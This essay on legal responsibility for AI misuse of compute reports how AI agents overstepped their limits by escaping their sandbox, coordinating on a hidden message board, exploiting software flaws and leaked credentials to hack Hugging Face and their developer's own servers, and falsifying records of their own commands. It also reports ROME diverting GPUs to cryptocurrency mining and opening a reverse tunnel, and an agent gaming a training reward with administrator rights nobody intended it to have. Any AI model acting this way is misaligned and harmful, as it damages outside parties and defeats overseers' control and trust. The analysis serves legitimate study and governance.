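# Who is responsible when an AI model's computing power is misused: access controls, harm and liability

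## The two views and the four kinds of case

An AI model's computing power is misused when the processors that run the model are used for a purpose their owner never approved, either by the model itself or by a person with no right to the model. Who is responsible for that misuse is a question in law and AI governance. It became pressing between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had entered another organisation's computers during testing. In the same period, Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found American lawyers divided over what existing law could do about such intrusions.

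In the simplest case, a developer, meaning the organisation that builds and trains a model, assigns it processors for a training run. Partway through, without breaking into anything, the model uses some of them for a job nobody asked for. ROME, an experimental model from a research team at Alibaba, did this when it mined cryptocurrency. Is that a harmful incident, and whose fault is it?

There are two competing views of who is responsible. Under the developer-responsibility view, whoever supplies the computing power and sets the model's permissions is responsible for what the model does with them. Under the unauthorised-access view, the harm lies in third parties gaining access they had no right to, and those third parties are to blame.

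### The technical terms

Suppose a wedding photographer rents a server for one night and has an AI model sort four thousand pictures on it. The compute is the processors and memory she rents, and the hours she rents them for. The sorting job, with its settings, is a workload. Its permissions let it read one folder and write to another, and the access controls are the password and network rules that restrict it to those two folders. She might also run the job in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine that keeps a mistake from spreading to her email or her accounts.

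The model works here as an agent, since it opens, compares and moves thousands of files without asking her about each one. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers define agents in much the same way, as software that uses models and tools to perform tasks with limited human direction.

The photographer is the deployer because she uses someone else's model. "Provider" is a looser word for whoever supplies the model or the compute in a given case, which may be the developer, the server company or both.

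If the model finishes the job at two in the morning and spends the rest of the night rendering videos nobody wanted, it has misused access it had. If it finds a flaw in the sandbox and opens another customer's files, it has broken in. An instruction to leave other folders alone does not stop either one. Philipp Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that a prompt can tell a model to stay inside a boundary, while a network rule or an identity policy can enforce it. The instruction is still good evidence of what the photographer meant to permit.

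### The case for holding the developer responsible

Dubach wrote about the best-known incident of 2026, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dubach accepts that the agents took many actions without a person approving each step, but adds, "People still selected the goal, evaluation design, tools, compute, and permissions."

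The view rests mostly on that premise. An agent can reach only what people gave it access to or failed to close off. Even its autonomy was a human choice, because somebody decided not to require a person's approval for each step. So the model's independence doesn't shift responsibility away from the people who started the run. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, reaches a similar conclusion from a management perspective in *The five-day gap*, arguing for governing the whole system through which a model can act, of which the model is only one part.

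Two lawsuits against OpenAI take this view. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued in September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that the law needs ways to trace such harms to a responsible human or company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

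California's legislature had already written part of the idea into law. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill behind that section, states the principle that people are responsible for harm however sophisticated or autonomous the tool is. The committee also reasoned that a company that can lose money over careless design or testing will spend money on safety, and that the developer is usually the party able to change the settings.

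OpenAI rejects both suits. A spokesperson called the first "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The company responded to the second by saying that California appeared to be singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In these press statements, OpenAI does not dispute that its people chose the goal and the tools.

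A better reply comes from an analogy that Laurie Voss (2026) relays in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*: taking the brakes off a car for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. Developers routinely weaken a model's refusals when they measure its hacking ability, to find the most it can do. OpenAI also tried to prevent this conduct with rules against it, training meant to instil those rules, and an isolated environment, though these measures failed. Dubach's premise establishes that the developer made the choices, but not that it made them carelessly, which is what matters for many legal purposes.

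Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to happen, because the owner knew what a tiger could do. Nelson was not sure that AI models are like tigers in unlocked cages. But if responsibility depends on what the owner knew and whether the cage was locked, a developer with good access controls and no warning of the danger would have some defense.

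The view also requires an owner to hold responsible. P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, accepts in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that company liability can deal with a case like OpenAI's, but objects that it does not cover agents with no owner.

### The case for locating the harm in unauthorised access

The opposing view holds that when a system uses a resource its owner assigned to it, nobody else has lost anything. The developer may have wasted electricity, but it paid for that electricity, so it has a management problem and nobody to compensate. On this view, injury begins when someone gets in without a right to, for instance with stolen keys, and reads or takes something or runs up a bill. That person usually acted on purpose. Pursuing the lawful developer instead punishes a party who never chose the wrong and takes effort away from catching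 the intruder.

Fewer people openly defend this view. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, came close to it at a congressional hearing in September 2026. Tucker reports that Patel wanted the bureau to pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, and thought it wrong to punish those who "created something lawfully and then a criminal took it". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker more narrowly that the companies did not set out to break in anywhere, and that any intention an agent may have had would be hard to attribute to them.

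Neither Patel nor Raj defends the whole view. Patel was explaining where the FBI should focus its resources, and Raj was discussing a criminal statute. Neither denied that a developer might owe money to a victim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who serves in the same administration as Patel, told lawmakers he opposed exempting AI labs from liability.

In its pure form, the view has trouble with the incidents that made the subject famous. It correctly places the harm at Hugging Face, which suffered unauthorised access, but the third party that got in was a piece of software. Voss finds the same problem in the American hacking statute. Every version of the offence that might apply requires somebody to have intended the access, but a model is not a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI meant it to go near Hugging Face. Voss does not think this can be right, because if a programmer tells a bot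 to make as much money as possible and the bot robs a bank, it seems absurd to conclude that nobody can be held responsible.

### Four kinds of liability

Part of the disagreement is about which kind of liability people have in mind.

Criminal liability means punishment by the state. For hacking, a prosecutor in the United States must generally prove both unauthorised access and a guilty state of mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes that state of mind as mostly intent, though recklessness is enough for some damage that follows intentional access.

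Negligence is liability for harm that a party causes by failing to take reasonable care. It is the usual rule in California, where a person is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property.

Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm its activity causes, no matter how careful it was. Blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals are the usual examples.

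Contractual liability arises when someone breaks a promise in an agreement, such as a cloud customer's promise not to mine cryptocurrency on the service. Experts who spoke to WIRED in August 2026 thought contract law might apply to rogue agents, depending on what the parties had signed. If an agent enters a stranger's servers, the stranger may not have signed any agreement.

The unauthorised-access view resembles criminal law, where courts look for a person with a guilty mind. The developer-responsibility view fits better with negligence or strict liability, and its supporters have to choose between the two. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says some people want AI companies to pay whenever an agent breaks out and does damage, while others would first ask whether the company was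 careless or the escape was an unforeseeable accident. Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, expects courts to stay with negligence if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The AI company Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

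### Four kinds of case

Different facts also support the two views, so someone who pictures a thief with a stolen password will tend to favor a different view from someone who pictures an AI agent escaping its test environment.

| Kind of case | Example | View that fits at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| A model misuses its developer's own compute | A training run spends processor time on cryptocurrency | Unauthorised access: nobody without a right got in, so nobody is the victim |
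| A model enters someone else's systems | An agent under test leaves its sandbox and opens another company's servers | Developer responsibility: the developer set up the test, and the victim had no part in it |
| An outsider takes over a model or its compute | A thief runs jobs with stolen keys | Unauthorised access: a person with no right to the compute chose the misuse |
| A legitimate customer breaks the terms | A paying user has an agent do work that the contract forbids | Neither: the customer had a right to be there, and the developer did not choose the purpose |

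Cases can be harder to classify than they first appear. If the developer in the top row rents the processors its model runs on, the cloud company has an interest too. A thief may have got in through a security gap that the provider left open, which makes Nelson's tiger relevant again. A single run can also move from one row to another if a model uses its own compute to look for a way out and then finds one.

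An ordinary customer's request can also lead to a case that doesn't fit neatly into one row. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took the place of somebody who had already signed up. The case belongs in the second row because the model entered someone else's system, but the goal came from the user rather than the developer. As far as anyone has said, the user did not ask for a hack. Responsibility may fall on the model's maker, the company that hosts it, the business that customised the agent or the user who gave it the task. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear the main share, and that hosts and deployers owe part where their own choices contributed.

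### Harm, cause and payment

Whether anyone was harmed, who caused the harm and who must pay are three separate questions, and the answers can come apart.

A victim may be harmed and receive no payment. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire forensic specialists, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for the time being. The amount due can also be unrelated to the victim's loss. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law, whatever the intrusion cost Hugging Face.

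The party that causes harm can also be different from the one that pays for it. When an employee does wrong on the job, the employer pays. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor quoted by eNCA, says that OpenAI would be liable if one of its staff had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Weil's reason, as Voss explains it, is that the rule about employers does not apply to a model, because a model is neither a person nor an employee.

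That does not leave companies free to blame their software. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the case in support of its bill.

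Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed that bill, arguing that it might prevent a defendant from showing that it had not caused the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shared the fault with somebody else. The enacted text in the California Civil Code meets this objection. A company cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI acted alone, but it can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

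On these three questions, the two views conflict less often than their supporters suppose. The unauthorised-access view is mainly a claim about harm, that nobody has been wronged if there was no intruder. The developer-responsibility view is mainly about who pays when someone has been wronged, and it rules out shifting the developer's liability to its model. A person could consistently hold that the cryptocurrency run injured nobody and that the same developer would have owed compensation if the run had spread to a neighbour's servers. The views conflict mainly over cause, when an outsider's deliberate act and a developer's careless setting both contributed to the same loss.

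## Establishing what the model had been permitted to do

Whether a developer's careless setting or someone else's act caused a loss depends on what the developer had allowed the model to do. An inquiry therefore starts by listing the model's actions. For each action, the investigator records whose machine it ran on and what permission the model held at the time, then gives it one of three marks.

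An action counts as permitted if the model had permission and used it for the purpose its grantor intended. Otherwise, it is either misuse of granted access or a break-in, as in the example of the photographer's server. The list also includes failed attempts, classified as if they had succeeded.

Only a machine's owner can give permission to use it. A developer may therefore let a model do anything on the developer's own servers, but cannot authorize it to use anyone else's. Whether the model had permission does not by itself determine who is to blame, because a break-in can happen despite good controls, and a model can do serious damage while acting within its permissions.

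The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is a good case to practise on because, between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents did things that deserve each of the three marks, on machines and accounts with at least four different owners. The records are also unusually full. OpenAI published a technical report with a timestamped table of events on 26 August, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) had come out a month earlier. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written while they worked.

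### What the test allowed

The agents in the incident were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a target program on a separate machine and had to break into it and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

The agents had been assigned to hack, so an investigator would be wrong to mark every attack as forbidden. The instructions set the limits by telling each agent to use one specified weakness in its own target and warning that any other approach would fail.

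OpenAI ran each job in its own isolated container, with tools such as a command line, a browser and a way to install software. It controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by workload. OpenAI meant some workloads to have no internet access. Some others could read web pages through a filtering service, and some could only install software packages.

OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog software product, for the packages. Artifactory fetched packages from public sources and stored them, so the containers never had to contact the outside world themselves. Many workloads signed in to it with the same credential. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, point out that Artifactory also does not keep users' activity separate. An agent in one container could see what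 agents in other containers were fetching.

OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses when customers run its models. These include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts instructing a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky steps. Leaving them out made the agents more likely to try something forbidden, but didn't change their permissions, because the credentials and network rules stayed the same. OpenAI later found that its production setup and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

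A flaw in the benchmark increased the incentive to exceed those limits. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent given one of those impossible targets had no permitted way to pass.

### The message board

The first notes appeared in May, during training runs. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it needed files in Google Drive, which the agent's container could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, which was an attempted break-in on OpenAI's own machine. It failed, but left a file in Artifactory.

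Four days later, an agent on a similar task was missing a protein database file. It left a note in Artifactory, the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using the service as a message board.

According to OpenAI, the agents built the board with credentials it had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI had issued those credentials for installing software, so this is a clear case of misusing granted access. The agents entered no system without permission, and the only machine involved belonged to OpenAI. Under the unauthorised-access view, there was no victim, and that would be hard to dispute if the incident had ended with the notes.

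On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June, agents exploited another flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights, and then created their own user accounts.

Both were break-ins, though the June one started from the same credential as the message board. On the message board, the agents used powers that came with the credential. In June, they gained powers that OpenAI had withheld and that Artifactory should have refused them. An investigator who recorded only which credential an agent had used would miss this difference.

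### Beyond OpenAI's network

After agent traffic knocked Artifactory offline, OpenAI rebuilt it in early July and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents reached the public internet again through the rebuilt service.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough, so the agent didn't need administrator access or a stolen password. OpenAI had removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw it knew about, but agents that could install packages could still leave messages.

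On 9 July agents took over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. The customer was running an application for a related hacking benchmark, and the application's endpoint, the address where it accepts requests, did not require a login. The agents exploited the application, gained full control inside the container, and launched their later activity from there. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

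The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and posted them to the board. Agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own code there on 11 July. They eventually ran it on 41 production workers, which process the datasets that users upload. They also took full control of at least one underlying server and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

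Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes unauthorised access by an autonomous agent system and states that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agents, but it could still classify the access as unauthorised because it had not given any of them permission.

The last group of actions took place back on OpenAI's machines. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container in the research environment and took control of the server it ran on. In a separate run, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. By the end of the day, agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of one of OpenAI's cloud clusters.

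OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the list should too. It was a break-in, but into the systems of the company that had started the test. It also set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

### What people decided

A list of the agents' actions leaves out the people who could have stopped them, so the investigator also records what those people decided, when they decided it, and what they knew at the time.

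| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found a takeover at administrator level | Took it offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog |
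| 7 July | They had blocked the known flaw, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by unidentified agents | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led back to ExploitGym, and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Began stopping the active runs on 19 July and had blocked the test completely by 20 July |
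| 23–25 July | An internal research model had driven most of the attack | Shut down the workloads using that family of models, then all training and use of the model itself |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), includes the inquiry of 17 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection three days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder in its own systems.

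The decision of 27 June raises the question of whether staff who know that agents are misusing a service, and let them continue, have permitted it. Arguably they have. An employer who watches employees borrow the company van every weekend and never objects will struggle to call it misuse later.

The argument for tacit permission is weak here. The responders knew about the board and the route through the network, but they did not find the administrator takeover until 5 July, so they could not have tacitly permitted it before then. Once they found it, they revoked the access. And nothing OpenAI tolerated on its own machines could give an agent a right to enter Hugging Face's.

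The marks therefore stay as they are, but the June alert does affect how much OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests, which bears on California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

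At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not find out why. An investigator should record this as unexplained rather than as a containment measure, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

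OpenAI has a great deal to lose from its own account of these events. The main check on that account comes from the three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

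The researchers also found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for information about an automated scorer. This corrected the first explanation, in OpenAI's (2026) statement of 21 July, which described models breaking in to obtain the test's solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. They had also read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

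An agent's motive doesn't change whether it had permission, but its written reasoning can help show what it understood the limits to be. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The researchers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, but they saw no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that the instructions were too vague to follow.

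A different explanation is that agents were following one another's orders. Some took on jobs that other agents had assigned, and the board developed its own rules for approving and vetoing plans. One agent asked for the board's consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering, an attempt to gain access by manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. None of this counts as permission, because an agent cannot grant access it never had. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

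The evidence for these findings was a copy of the main board, with about 1.2 million entries, and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To see how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. There was far too much material to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked samples by hand. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

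The researchers' independence was also limited. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates and could remove non-public information. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation's scope matters most for the list. Nearly all the material dates from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the message board in May, the break-in of 19 July, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. For entries on those subjects, including the decision to leave the test running on 27 June, the investigator still depends largely on OpenAI's account.

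Even a complete set of transcripts would need checking. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined, agents had falsified the record of their own commands. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but the tampering is a good reason to compare a developer's records with someone else's.

Hugging Face logged about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. An independent study published in September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public web links, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own evidence. The record still has gaps. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into a clean log, because someone may have had the power to send an unauthorised package even if none went out.

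### The marked list

Six actions are enough to show how the marks fall.

| Action | Owner | Permission held | Control that failed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes for other agents in Artifactory, from May | OpenAI | Shared credential for installing software | No barrier between users of the service | Misuse of granted access |
| Reaching the internet through Artifactory, 8–9 July | OpenAI | Package installation only | Network rules stopped the direct route, but a flaw in Artifactory opened an indirect one | Break-in |
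| Taking over the container on Modal, 9 July | A customer of Modal | None, though the endpoint asked for no login | The customer's application | Break-in |
| Using exposed Hugging Face credentials, from 10 July | Individual users, on Hugging Face's platform | None of the agents' own | Users' secrecy about their credentials | Break-in, but open to dispute |
| Running code on 41 production workers, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | None | Flaws in the software that processes datasets | Break-in |
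| Taking control of servers and a cloud cluster, 19 July | OpenAI | Use of a test container | Container isolation, and keys left readable after an earlier break-in | Break-in |

These findings slightly weaken both views of responsibility. The developer-responsibility view relies on the developer having set the permissions, but of the six actions, only the message board stayed within the permissions OpenAI had set. For the other five, the view's supporters have to rely on OpenAI's other choices about what to test, how to contain it, and whether to restart. The unauthorised-access view is right that the damage to outsiders came through break-ins, but the developer's own software carried them out while running on the developer's own compute.

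### Credentials left in the open

The dispute over the fourth action is about whether using a published password counts as a break-in. The owners had left the credentials where anyone could find them, and Hugging Face's login system worked as designed when it accepted them. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its 28 July update, which reported that models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It classed these as access to individual accounts rather than to the services themselves, and added that in two of the accounts the models had only read data.

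But using a credential requires its owner's permission, and these owners had not given it to the agents. A hotel guest who drops a key card in the lobby has not invited strangers into the room. These cases are therefore better marked as break-ins. The owners' carelessness belongs in the column for failed controls, where it can count later if the parties divide the loss.

The Modal container seems to raise the same problem, but it is easier to resolve if the investigator treats sending a request and taking control of the container as separate acts. Anyone on the internet could send a request to an endpoint that required no login, and the customer may well have wanted people to do so. The lack of a login did not give anyone permission to exploit the application to take control of the container. Computer-crime law has its own tests for authorisation, which may draw the line elsewhere.

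### Permissions wider than anyone intended

Sometimes a model does have permission, but the permission is broader than anyone intended. During training, OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The agent couldn't set the time through the site. It discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights, which nobody had meant to give it, and used them to change the time.

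The training process then rewarded the result automatically, based only on whether the post showed the right time. No person had reviewed the method and accepted it, so the reward was not approval. This is still misuse of granted access, and the record should also include the developer's error in granting it.

Web access is more difficult to deal with, because reading and writing are hard to separate. In May, OpenAI gave some workloads filtered access to look things up. On 26 May, agents used it to send commands to Hugging Face with six exposed credentials and set up a small relay program there. In July, according to Swarm traces, agents that could at first only load pages found a way to send data and run code by combining ordinary public websites. Loading any one of those pages might have looked harmless. The investigator has to assess the combined result, since a rule against sending data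 has little effect if a hundred permitted steps add up to sending it.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents also posted 18,000 messages on a publicly readable German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. OpenAI had intended the agents' environment to prevent posting. The messages shared test answers and ways around the sandbox. Some also discussed how to attack the wiki, but an attack would be marked separately only if an agent attempted it.

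The investigator first has to establish whose agents they were. According to the posts themselves, OpenAI's agents wrote them, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's". Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, partly by searching for odd names and repeated phrases. That is enough to open an inquiry, but a developer's own logs would be much better evidence.

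The hardest case to classify came from Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, Irregular was running hacking exercises that were meant to be offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the exercise and attacked it.

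The model stayed within what the tester had allowed, since its instructions named the target and the network didn't block it. But the website's owner had not allowed the attack, so by that standard it was a break-in. The list should record the attack as permitted by the tester but not by the website's owner. The tester's permission explains how the model came to attack the site, but only the website's owner could have authorized the attack.

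## Deciding whether anyone was harmed

A break-in or misuse may not harm anyone, so after identifying one, the investigator needs to find out who, if anyone, was harmed.

Harm was easy to establish for Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and hire specialists. ROME is one of the hardest cases because the model used its own developer's processors for a job nobody wanted, and nobody has identified an outsider who was harmed.

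### How the team found the mining

The technical paper *Let It Flow* (2025) introduced ROME, a model trained by an Alibaba-affiliated group called the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team. The group trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly, here with tools and running code, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Most of the paper is about making this training efficient. The mining takes up two paragraphs of section 3.1.4, which is about safety data.

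Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. The training figures had shown no sign of these violations. Some alerts were about attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network. Others were about traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do huge amounts of calculation to earn coins.

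The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as misconfigured rules on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and executing code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the relevant commands itself. The commands were not requested or needed for any task.

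Matching timestamps alone would be weak evidence, since an intruder could have been active during training. The logs are much stronger evidence because they record the commands, but Section 3.1.4 reproduces none of them. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The public account therefore rests on the team's own description.

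The team reports that ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Because this kind of connection starts from the inside, a firewall that blocks incoming connections may not stop it, and an outside computer can then use it to get back in. The team also reports that ROME diverted graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most models, from training to mining cryptocurrency. The mining counts as misuse of granted access because the team had supplied those GPUs. The tunnel and the probing look more like break-ins, whether or not they succeeded.

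### The harms the team named

According to the team, the mining diverted compute from training, inflated operating costs, and created "clear legal and reputational exposure".

The first two may be two descriptions of the same loss. If the team had already paid for the GPUs, it lost the training they would have done. If it rented more GPUs to catch up, it lost the extra rent. Adding the value of the lost training to the cost of replacing it would count one loss twice. Exposure is a risk rather than a loss. Somebody might sue the company or think less of it, but the team does not report that anybody has.

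The section gives no number of GPUs or hours, no cost, and no amount of cryptocurrency, so the mining could have cost ten dollars or a hundred thousand. It also contains no information on where any coins went or whether a training run finished late, and it does not name an outside victim or the owner of the address at the other end of the tunnel.

Press accounts changed some details. Axios describes an agent "attempting" to mine, but the team reports that the model did repurpose the GPUs. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* adds that such mining could expose users to legal and reputational damage, but section 3.1.4 of the paper does not mention users. An investigator should follow the paper on both points.

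The team's own list leaves out the cost of responding to the incident. Team members had to investigate the alerts, go through logs from the whole dataset, and build new training examples to discourage this kind of behaviour. That work may well have cost more than the mining did. Whether it counts as harm depends on the legal rule, as two California examples below show.

### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about what harm is, and two of their accounts treat ROME differently.

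On the comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. To apply this to ROME, the investigator must work out what the GPUs would otherwise have been doing. If they would have been training the model, the developer lost that training. If they would have sat idle, the developer lost some electricity.

Whether a developer was harmed does not depend on who was at fault. When a model mines cryptocurrency for ten hours on GPUs that should have been training, a developer with excellent access controls loses the same ten hours as a developer with none. Better controls might have reduced the loss by stopping the mining sooner, but deciding who was responsible for the controls does not change the loss that occurred. People can harm themselves, so a supporter of either view cannot argue that the developer was unharmed because it had set the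 permissions itself.

The account has a well-known weakness. Suppose a faulty script was about to waste the same GPUs for the same ten hours, but the mining started first. The training would have stopped either way, so on the simplest version of the account the mining harmed nobody, which seems wrong. Philosophers have proposed several fixes but have not agreed on one.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked which conduct the criminal law may forbid. For that purpose, he counted something as a harm only if it set back a person's interests and also wronged that person, by violating their rights without justification or excuse. A bakery that loses customers to a better bakery has suffered a setback, but nobody has wronged it. Feinberg's account mostly adds a condition to the comparative account, because an investigator still has to measure the setback against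 what would otherwise have happened.

On Feinberg's account, consent can affect whether someone was harmed, because harm requires that the person was wronged. Feinberg accepted the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. Suppose a developer tells a model to use spare GPUs however it likes, and the model mines cryptocurrency. The developer pays for the electricity, but it agreed to that use, so it was not harmed. Responsibility for permissions can therefore change the answer, provided the permissions show what the owner agreed to.

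The team first suspected that an outsider had broken in. If an outsider had mined on the same GPUs for the same hours, the developer would have suffered the same harm on the comparative account as it did from ROME. On Feinberg's account, the outsider would clearly have wronged the developer, but it is doubtful that ROME did.

The doubt arises because a wrong needs a wrongdoer. If a model cannot be morally responsible for anything, its mining is more like an equipment failure than a theft, and only the developer's own staff could have wronged the developer. This is the best argument for treating ROME as a management problem, but it holds only if the developer alone bears the loss. If someone else owns the compute or is waiting to use it, the developer's carelessness can wrong that person.

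### Whether granting compute is consent to every use

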